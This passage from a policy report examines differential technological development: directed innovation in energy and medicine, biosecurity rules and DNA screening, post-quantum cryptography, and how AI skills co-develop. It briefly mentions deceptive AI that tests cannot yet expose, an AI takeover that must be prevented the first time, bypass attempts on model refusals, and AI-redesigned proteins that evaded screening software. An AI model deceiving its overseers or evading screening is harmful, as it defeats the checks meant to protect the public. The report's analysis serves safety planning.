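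No single actor controls AI development, either. ASML comes close to having that control over chips, but several companies in rival countries build frontier models. These conditions make temporary control over the most expensive systems much more feasible than permanently keeping an AI capability out of everyone's hands.

### Moving a date and reversing an order

A successful intervention may still leave the order unchanged. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous capability to arrive *G* months before the defence against it, and their uncertainty about the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ months. The chance that the defence comes first is

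Φ(−G/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If G is 6 and σ is 12, the chance is 31 per cent, and bringing the defence forward by six months raises it to 50 per cent. If G is 60 and σ is 24, the same effort raises it only from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. The shorter gap still reduces the time without protection, but it will almost certainly not reverse the order.

Dafoe doubts that anyone can do much to change when major AI breakthroughs happen. Researchers understood the main ideas behind training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing power is cheap, many more people can experiment, so somebody will probably find the next idea soon even if the first team gives up.

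The same reasoning applies to safety methods that companies need for their products. Dafoe suggests that safety researchers may have brought RLHF forward by about two years. He still considers safety research a very good investment overall.

He also warns that steering requires someone to find two paths that are both practical. Anyone who can reliably spot the next practical technology could build a business on it, so others are probably already pursuing the obvious choices. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replies that alignment doesn't require such a choice, because every company already does some of it and funders can pay for more.

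How much researchers can do in advance depends on the problem. Engineers can strengthen hospital computers against cyberattacks before a more capable AI attacker exists. They can't fully test a method for detecting AI deception until a system can deceive them. Dafoe mentions that deception might become a problem only around the time AI becomes very powerful, and that companies would have had little commercial reason to solve it before then. Researchers can start on it with weaker systems, but they may have to finish the work during the pause before deployment that Bostrom favours.

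## How well has policy redirected innovation in energy, medicine and defence?

Governments have often tried to speed up the development of particular technologies, and economists have measured the effects of some of these attempts. The best evidence comes from energy, where taxes, subsidies and regulations gave companies a reason to work on cleaner technology. Wartime research and vaccines show what governments can achieve when they fund the work directly.

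### Why research follows prices and markets

Much of the economic work builds on the theory in Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), in which inventors work on whatever they expect to be most profitable. The price effect draws them towards scarce goods, which sell for more, and the market-size effect draws them towards widely used goods, because they can sell an improvement to more customers.

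Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one good can replace the other. If buyers can easily switch, scarcity doesn't raise the price much, so research goes to the technology that is already ahead. If buyers need both goods together, the scarce one becomes expensive and research goes to the technology that lags behind. For example, a company with excellent electric motors and poor batteries has a strong reason to work on batteries.

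Medicine provides good evidence of the market-size effect. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied how the ageing of the American population, which drug companies can't influence, changed the number of potential customers for different drugs. In 2004 they estimated that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to roughly 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs.

### How a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect

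Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to pollution. In their model, the economy uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power. Scientists choose which to improve, and each success builds on the existing technology. The profit from clean research, divided by the profit from dirty research, is

R = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d),

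where *c* stands for clean and *d* for dirty. Here η is the chance that research succeeds, *p* is the price of the input, *L* is the number of workers who produce it, *A* is the level of its technology and α is the share of income that goes to machines. The price term is the price effect and the labour term is the market-size effect. The last term is the advantage of building on better technology.

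Prices and employment themselves depend on technology. Working them out, and ignoring progress within a single period, gives

R = (η_c/η_d) × (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between technologies. If ε is 3, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of coal power cuts its relative use by about 3 per cent. Researchers favour the more advanced technology when ε is above 1 and the less advanced one when it is below 1.

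Suppose clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, research on each is equally likely to succeed, α is 1/3 and ε is 3. Clean research then earns only 40 per cent as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty technology and the gap grows. A subsidy that raises the profits from clean research by a little over 150 per cent would make them all switch. If clean technology then improves by 2 per cent a year, it catches up in about 35 years. The government can shrink the subsidy as the gap closes and end it once clean research is more profitable without it.

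Delay makes the switch harder. If the government waits ten years while coal technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the subsidy must start at about 230 per cent and last about 45 years.

Redirecting research doesn't always stop pollution, however. With α at 1/3, the model has the following outcomes.

| Relation between clean and dirty inputs | ε | What happens after a temporary research subsidy | What prevents disaster |
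|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 1.5 or more | Research stays clean and dirty production stops growing | The temporary subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Weak substitutes | Between 1 and 1.5 | Research stays clean but dirty production keeps growing | Permanent regulation |
| Complements | Below 1 | Research returns to its old long-run split | An end to long-run growth |

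When clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, better clean technology can increase dirty production, because it makes the whole economy richer and so raises demand for the dirty input too. If the elasticity of substitution (ε) is 1.2 and clean technology improves by 2 per cent a year, dirty production grows by about 0.4 per cent a year even if dirty technology doesn't improve.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce current emissions and a research subsidy to change what scientists work on. In one of their simulations, a government that uses only the tax has to start it 40 times higher than one that uses both. They also find that production can lag far behind research, depending on ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. Clean inputs make up 90 per cent of the total within 30 years when ε is 10, but take more than 100 years to reach that share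 when ε is 3, even when all research switches to clean technology immediately.

### How inventors responded to energy prices

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested whether inventors respond this way, using American patents from 1970 to 1994. Inventors reacted almost immediately after oil prices jumped in 1973. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, counts 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, by year of application. Popp (2002) estimated across 11 energy technologies that doubling energy prices eventually raises their share of all patents by about 28 per cent, with more than half of the effect arriving within five years.

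Not every technology responded. In an earlier draft, Popp (1999) noted that fuel cells, for instance, did not see the same jump during the energy crises. Even where patenting rose, it usually peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to the best ideas running out. Later inventors were less likely to cite newer energy patents, which suggests that those patents were less useful to build on. A sudden increase in funding can therefore produce results quickly but become less productive after a few years.

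*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) provides a stronger test, because it compares car makers that faced different fuel prices at the same time. Each company's average fuel price depends on the countries where it sells, as Hémous (2024), one of the researchers, explains in his lecture *Green Innovation*. A company that sells mainly where fuel taxes are high has more reason to work on electric cars. The researchers classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty. In their main estimates, a 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 5 or 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Companies with a history of dirty patents also tended to produce more of them, a pattern called path dependence.

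Other policies have had smaller effects. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies covered by the European Union's carbon market with similar companies outside it. They estimated in 2016 that the market raised low-carbon patenting among the regulated companies by less than 10 per cent, which explained only about 1 per cent of the overall increase. The effect of high prices may also fade. Sterlacchini (2018), in *Trends and determinants of energy innovations*, discusses a later fall in energy patenting in light of a steep drop in oil prices. The theory predicts such a fall if clean technology has not caught up when the incentive disappears.

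Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because most have little commercial value and some inventors prefer secrecy. They are a better guide to what companies were trying to invent than to whether anyone used the inventions.

### A rule can change what inventors try to improve

The design of a policy also affects what inventors improve. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained anything by exceeding 90 per cent.

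The Clean Air Act of 1990 instead gave power companies a limited number of tradable pollution permits, so they could save money by cutting emissions further. They patented fewer scrubber inventions than before, but the new knowledge raised removal efficiency by about 1.7 per cent a year. In 1995, the first year of trading, power companies installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent of sulphur dioxide.

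### Why solar panels became cheap

Subsidies for research and subsidies for buyers both helped solar power. The price of solar panels fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. On average, it fell by about 20 per cent each time total production to date doubled. If this pattern holds, the price after *n* doublings is

P = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ,

where P₀ is the starting price. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as much production, cut the price by about 89 per cent.

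Governments may be able to make a technology cheaper by paying people to buy it early, as Germany did for solar power from 2000. But people also buy more panels when panels get cheaper for unrelated reasons. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes of the fall in cost with a detailed model of what goes into a panel. They estimated in 2018 that private research, larger factories and manufacturing experience explained about 60 per cent of the fall from 1980 to 2012. A growing market encourages all three, so the policies that created the market probably deserve much of the credit.

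Not every technology gets cheaper with experience. Nuclear power stations in the United States became more expensive as companies built more of them. Solar panels, by contrast, are small and identical, so factories get many chances to improve how they make them.

### What governments achieved in war and in a pandemic

During the Second World War, the United States government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent roughly half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared later patenting in fields and places that received different amounts of this money. They found that the spending shifted American invention towards the fields it favoured, and that its effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The office chose promising fields such as electronics, which would probably have grown somewhat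 anyway, but that alone does not easily explain the lasting local effects.

Some of the office's work produced protective technology in time for it to be used in the war. In the summer of 1944, Germany launched thousands of V-1 flying bombs at Britain. By late August, American radar and a new fuse that exploded shells near their target were helping British and American gunners destroy most of the bombs that came within range. The office also helped to turn penicillin into a mass-produced drug. American companies had enough for only a few patients in early 1942, but made about 2.3 million doses for the Normandy landings in June 1944. They succeeded by growing the mould in large tanks, while an expensive attempt to make the drug by chemical synthesis failed. Because the government could pay for both methods, it didn't need to know in advance which would work.

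But the same office also managed the early work on the atomic bomb. Money and urgency speed up whatever a government wants, including weapons.

In May 2020 the United States began Operation Warp Speed, which spent well over $10 billion on vaccines and treatments for COVID-19. It backed several vaccines based on different methods and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. American regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed before then, had taken about four years.

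It is hard to say how much of this speed came from the programme. Pfizer took an advance order from the government but no money for research, and Britain authorised its vaccine before the United States did. Both successful companies also relied on decades of earlier research into messenger RNA, the molecule their vaccines use. The programme's clearest contribution was to manufacturing, where companies would normally wait for trial results before building capacity. Even there, it fell far short of its original goal of 300 million doses by January 2021.

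Money and urgency can't produce a technology when the necessary science is missing. Governments have funded HIV vaccine research since the 1980s, but no vaccine yet works well enough for general use.

### Does choosing a mission work?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments should deliberately redirect innovation more often. She thinks they should set ambitious goals with deadlines, such as making a certain number of cities carbon-neutral by 2030, and support many competing ways to reach them. She rejects the idea that governments should only correct market failures. For example, public money paid for much of the research behind the internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens, which Apple later combined in the iPhone. Her main model is the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon in 1969.

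Critics reply that Mazzucato mostly studies missions that succeeded. In 1971 President Nixon started the "war on cancer", which funded much useful biology but didn't deliver the rapid cures its supporters hoped for. In 1980 the United States created a corporation to make synthetic fuels on an enormous scale, and Congress closed it six years later after oil prices fell. Anyone who judges missions only by Apollo, radar and penicillin will overestimate the chance that the next one succeeds. Mazzucato accepts that many projects will fail, and compares the government to an investor whose few successes pay for the failures. Testing that comparison would require counting the failures and what they cost.

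Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley avoided part of this problem by measuring one mission's economic effects. They used declassified American intelligence reports to identify which Soviet space technologies worried American officials, then found the places whose inventors already worked on similar technologies. These places received extra space contracts for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Manufacturing in space-related industries grew there, but by about as much as it would have with other kinds of government spending.

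This is evidence against the claim that space research is unusually good at creating growth. It doesn't show that missions fail to steer technology, because Apollo did reach the Moon. A safety mission could likewise succeed without doing much for the economy.

A better objection is that Apollo's goal was unusually well suited to directed innovation. In the 1970s the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon couldn't fix its poor city districts. Engineers agreed on what counted as a Moon landing and a single agency could buy everything it needed, whereas people disagreed about what poor districts needed and no agency controlled the result. Mazzucato acknowledges that social missions are harder for reasons like these.

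### Steering AI towards better jobs

Economists have recently applied similar reasoning to AI, mainly to protect workers. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu connects his work on innovation to his work on institutions. His framework describes how a society could divide its income, both with its current technology and with others it could choose. In 2023, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing employment and equipment more equally, because American taxes favour companies that replace workers with machines. They also wanted more public funding for AI that helps people do their jobs.

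In *Steering Technological Progress* (2020), Korinek and Stiglitz compare the technologies that companies choose with those that a planner would choose to help poorer people. In an invented example, an AI assistant would bring workers $80 and owners $20, while an AI that replaces workers would cost them $20 and bring owners $150. The second AI creates more total wealth, $130 against $100. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to workers as to owners, the assistant provides 260 units of benefit and the replacement only 90. The planner would therefore tax the replacement or subsidise the assistant. If the government could easily move money between people, it would do better to allow the replacement and compensate the workers.

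Because of that condition, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is more valuable when social safety nets work badly. They also find that its value rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but falls past a certain point, when governments should rely more on redistribution. By the same logic, steering for safety is more valuable when nobody can repair the harm afterwards.

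### How much carries over to AI safety?

The most encouraging result in the 2012 model applies when a clean technology can replace a dirty one. The equivalent in AI is narrow programs that can replace a general-purpose agent. But general models already have the larger market and the more advanced technology, so a subsidy for narrow systems would have to be large and long-lasting.

Most safety research is more like a scrubber, which is used with a coal plant, than a solar panel, which replaces one, because a method for aligning AI is useless without an AI to align. When technologies are complements, companies have some reason to work on whichever lags behind. This helps explain why AI companies invested in getting models to follow instructions. It also suggests that temporary funding for safety won't permanently change how researchers divide their time. A temporary grant could still be worthwhile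 if it helps researchers develop a method before a particular danger arrives.

Another difference is that in the model's basic version, better coal technology doesn't help anyone invent solar panels. Stronger AI systems do help safety researchers, so delay doesn't always put safety research further behind, though it can leave less time to finish that research.

Weak private demand is a more serious problem. Power companies bought scrubbers because the law required it, and vaccine makers knew that governments would pay. A company that learns to detect deception by its own models bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit may go to people who never buy its products. Public opinion could create some of the missing demand. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, a study of 8,562 companies with car patents, found that companies more exposed to environmentally minded attitudes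 were more likely to develop clean technology, especially where competition was strong. Competition might therefore favour safer AI if customers cared about safety and could recognise it, although it can also make developers careless when customers can't tell which AI is safer.

The timing is also less favourable for AI. A response that is mostly complete after five years is quick in energy, but several generations of AI models would come out in that time. Direct funding can work faster, but Warp Speed was fast partly because the vaccine methods were nearly ready. Researchers don't yet have a comparable method for aligning an AI much more capable than they are.

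A carbon tax works because officials can calculate a company's emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody can calculate an AI model's danger from its size or sales. If the law required models to pass a fixed safety test, developers would probably find cheaper ways to pass it, as scrubber makers did before 1990. Rewarding higher scores would encourage further improvement, but this would help only if the scores reflected real danger.

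Pfizer's main vaccine trial recorded 162 cases of COVID-19 among people who received a placebo and 8 among a similar number who received the vaccine. Researchers can run comparable tests for some AI problems, such as how often attempts to bypass a model's refusals succeed, but not for an AI takeover, which they need to prevent the first time. Governments will therefore find it easiest to pay for progress on frequent, countable failures, even if rarer ones matter more.

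## What do biosecurity and cryptography show about building defences early?

Biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms, is the closest anyone has come to deliberately applying both halves of differential technological development. Since 2014 the US government has tried to slow research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Governments and charities have also paid for faster vaccine development, earlier outbreak detection and checks on who buys synthetic DNA.

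### Slowing research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and most of the dispute over it is about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say these experiments help them design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let 10 of them continue.

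In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a framework under which a health department committee reviewed risky proposals before they were funded. The committee reviewed only three projects in its first several years. A new policy in May 2024 was broader than this framework but narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Universities had a year to prepare. One day before the policy took effect, the White House issued an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

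NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research two days later. But in September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), almost 11 months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of work, such as making an organism spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that only might have such a result go to an independent panel, which should normally answer within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied more on lists of dangerous organisms.

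Much therefore depends on how officials classify each project. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A professional society of microbiologists told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

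Their concern has some support. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that those projects remain paused for now. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Pausing this work may have delayed protection more than it reduced danger.

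The policy also leaves gaps. It only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar rules. It generally allows researchers to design biological agents on a computer, but anyone seeking federal money to build a dangerous design must follow the same rules as other applicants. This distinction protects a lot of useful software research, but it also lets AI tools for biology improve while officials are still deciding how to oversee the laboratory work.

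### Vaccines within 100 days

A vaccine platform is a production method that manufacturers can reuse against a new disease. With messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, they change the genetic instructions and keep most of the process the same. In 2020 Moderna shipped doses for its first trial 42 days after settling on a design. Most of the remaining delay came from trials and manufacturing.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund, wants a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of recognising a new threat. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's first authorisation of a vaccine. CEPI plans to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, so that less work remains when a new virus from one of them appears. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting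 the target would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths from COVID-19. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 programme, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit.

The United States had been a leading supporter of mRNA vaccines, partly through Operation Warp Speed. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards worth up to $766 million for Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccines. In August it said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines did not protect well against upper respiratory infections and that he would move the money to other platforms. But mRNA vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness from COVID-19, and few other methods could produce a new vaccine as quickly.

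When a funder withdraws, the published science survives, but companies can lose trained staff, trial results and manufacturing capacity that would take years to replace. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay up to $54 million towards a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. This fits Sandberg's point that a protective project needs only one willing funder, although CEPI offered much less than the United States had withdrawn.

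### Finding outbreaks and cleaning the air

Tests for known viruses can miss a new disease. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of genetic material from everything in a sample, such as sewage, so analysts can notice an unfamiliar organism that is becoming more common.

A new virus is hard to detect because it makes up very little of the sample. Suppose it accounts for one fragment in ten million when 1 per cent of a city is infected. If a laboratory reads a billion fragments, about 100 will come from the virus. When only one person in 10,000 is infected, the laboratory will find about one, which is too few to recognise a new threat. Reading ten times as many fragments lets analysts detect an outbreak at a tenth of the size. If infections double every five days, that gives them about 17 days of extra warning (5 × log₂10).

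The United States has a limited version of such a system. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects nasal swabs from volunteers at airports, and in 2021 this programme found a COVID-19 variant 43 days before anyone else reported it in the country. But the programme mostly looks for known viruses. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the national wastewater monitoring budget from $125 million a year to about $25 million.

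Germicidal ultraviolet light doesn't require anyone to identify the disease first. It damages the genetic material or proteins of microbes in the air. Engineers have known about it since the 1930s, and a newer form called far-UVC seems safe enough to shine directly into occupied rooms within recommended limits. If ventilation replaces the air *v* times an hour and the lamps remove live microbes as fast as *u* further air changes would, the fraction of airborne microbes that remains is

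v / (v + u).

In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested five far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber while continuously spraying bacteria into it. The chamber had three air changes an hour, and the lamps reduced the bacteria as much as another 184 would have, to 1.6 per cent of the level with ventilation alone.

Results in ordinary buildings are less impressive. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues tested commercial ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes and reported in 2025 that the rate of respiratory infections was 9 per cent lower with the units on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate analysis of weekly cases found a modest reduction. People also catch infections in places without lamps, so cleaning the air in some rooms can't prevent every case. Few buildings use far-UVC, and without larger trials it is hard to persuade owners to pay for it.

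### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies. To prevent misuse, a company can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2002 scientists showed that they could make poliovirus chemically, and in the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). For years companies screened orders voluntarily.

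The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) told agencies to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen orders. The 2025 executive order called for replacing this framework too. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

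Under the new policy, suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, which companies assessed for themselves under earlier rules. New benchtop machines that print DNA must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

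But the policy applies only to buyers with federal life sciences funding. A supplier with no such customers has little reason to pay for screening, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require it across the whole market. In a June 2026 letter, published as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former officials also called for mandatory screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

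*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts NIST will have enough money for the work it must do in a short time. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall adds that many older benchtop machines remain in use and that vaccines and hospital preparation also need more resources.

False alarms make screening labour-intensive. Suppose, hypothetically, that one order in 100,000 is malicious and that a system flags 90 per cent of malicious orders and 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. Among a million orders, it would catch nine of the ten malicious ones but also flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so staff would have to investigate more than 100 harmless orders for each dangerous one they found. This is why knowing the customer matters as much as recognising the sequence.

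*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which take account of these costs. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate buyers to get DNA cheaply and easily, and potential attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

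Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and co-authors reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised the corresponding DNA. They worked with screening developers on a patch and distributed it before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws. The patch greatly improved detection but didn't catch everything. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so the study didn't show that the redesigned versions would be harmful. Finding the gap helped defenders only because the researchers already knew which companies to warn, and those companies had software they could update.

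### Does AI help laboratory novices?

How soon these defences are needed depends partly on how much AI helps untrained people. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Most such tests ask models questions, so they can't show whether a beginner could follow the answers in a laboratory.

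In a randomised trial published in 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt safe tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use leading AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. The main result showed no significant difference between the groups. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

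These percentages correspond to four and five people. So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect of AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was clearly more than chance. A later analysis of all five estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

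The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months. It provides little evidence about people with some training, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would show whether the danger is approaching. But an eight-week trial takes months to arrange and analyse, and companies may release new models before it is finished.

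### Why cryptography went further

Sandberg calls encryption that can resist quantum computers a clear example of differential technological development. Much of the internet's security depends on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. No publicly known machine can yet do this for the keys people use. But Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a common type of key in under a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated that a faster attack would need 20 million qubits.

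In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for replacements for the public-key methods that quantum computers could break, and it received 82 proposals. Researchers then spent years trying to break them. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one promising candidate in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before anyone had made it a standard. NIST published the first three standards from this process in August 2024.

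One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. It rests on a more structured version of this equation:

b = As + e (mod q).

Here *A* is a public table of numbers, *s* is a secret list, *e* is a list of small random errors, and "mod *q*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *q*. Without the errors, anyone who knew *A* and *b* could find *s* by ordinary algebra, but researchers know of no efficient way to find it when the errors are included, even on a quantum computer.

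Having the standard first doesn't guarantee that protection arrives in time, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If *x* is the number of years data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years an organisation needs to change its systems, and *z* is the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists, then some data will be exposed if

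x + y > z.

A hospital that must protect records for 15 years and needs eight years to change its systems is already late if a quantum computer able to break its current encryption will arrive in under 23 years.

Adoption of post-quantum cryptography has been quick where a few large companies control the software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in October 2025 that over half of its human web traffic used post-quantum key agreement. Most of those users had only updated their browsers. Replacing digital signatures and old equipment is slower. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems to the new methods would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035.

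Cryptographers knew from Shor's algorithm which methods would fail. They could test proposed replacements on ordinary computers by trying to break them, although surviving those attacks doesn't prove that a method is secure. NIST could then turn the methods that survived into standards that governments and companies would adopt. Vaccine developers can test their products well but don't know which disease will come next. Far-UVC protects against many diseases, but building owners have no widely accepted measure of how many infections it will prevent.

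NIST has begun to play a role in DNA screening similar to its role in cryptography, but screening will remain less open. Cryptographers publish their methods in full and invite everyone to attack them, since a good method stays secure as long as its keys are secret. Screening developers can't publish as much, because a public list of what their systems miss would help attackers. Fewer people can therefore look for weaknesses in screening, which makes NIST's own tests more important.

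Researchers don't yet agree on how a deceptive AI model would behave or which test would reliably expose one, so a standards body would have little to standardise. Smaller problems, such as protecting a model's stored parameters from theft, resemble cryptography much more closely.

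## Can developers choose which skills a model gains first?

A funder can pay for a protective technology such as a vaccine on its own, but a developer trains an AI model's protective and dangerous skills together in one network. If developers could control a model's capability profile (what it does well and badly), they could apply differential technological development within a single model. For example, they might make it good at spotting mistakes before it becomes good at designing viruses.

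### Why skills rise together

Test results suggest that this is difficult, because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch also gives each model a single capability score, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale.

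Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch warns, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a general level, which varies between models with variance *G*, and an independent skill specific to that test, with variance *S*. The correlation between two tests is then

G / (G + S).

If S is 1 and the models span several years, G might be 4 and the correlation 0.8. Among models released within a few months of each other, G might be 0.5, and the correlation would fall to 0.33. A high correlation over many years therefore doesn't show that developers have little choice about their next model.

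Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, the method behind Ren and colleagues' capability score, to benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight. But studies differ on how many separate skills there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one group found three factors in language models' results in 2023, while another researcher found only one.

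Pretraining is one reason for a general factor. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Predicting a chemistry lecture requires grammar, arithmetic and some logic as well as chemistry, and the model can use all of these elsewhere. A model can learn even from small amounts of relevant text. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

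Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the others, so a developer can only improve them all together. In the "contingent" world, skills are separate and rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second component of models' benchmark scores, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Those models were good at operating computers and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training material stronger evidence.

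People who want to steer AI are better off if the order in which models gain skills depends on developers' choices. A developer could then advance a protective skill without advancing a dangerous one, but someone would have to fund the protective skill.

### Where uneven profiles come from

Bengio and colleagues call current AI capabilities "jagged". Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, yet they still struggled to count the objects in an image. Progress was especially strong in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, and increasingly came from training after pretraining.

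Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for completing tasks as well as for giving answers that people prefer. It is easiest where a program can do the scoring, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Skills that can be checked automatically therefore tend to advance first, whether or not they make the world safer.

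Tools also change a model's mix of skills. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that lacks a fact can search for it. Developers can add or withhold tools without retraining the model, but users of an open-weight model can supply the tools its developers withhold.

### Leaving knowledge out

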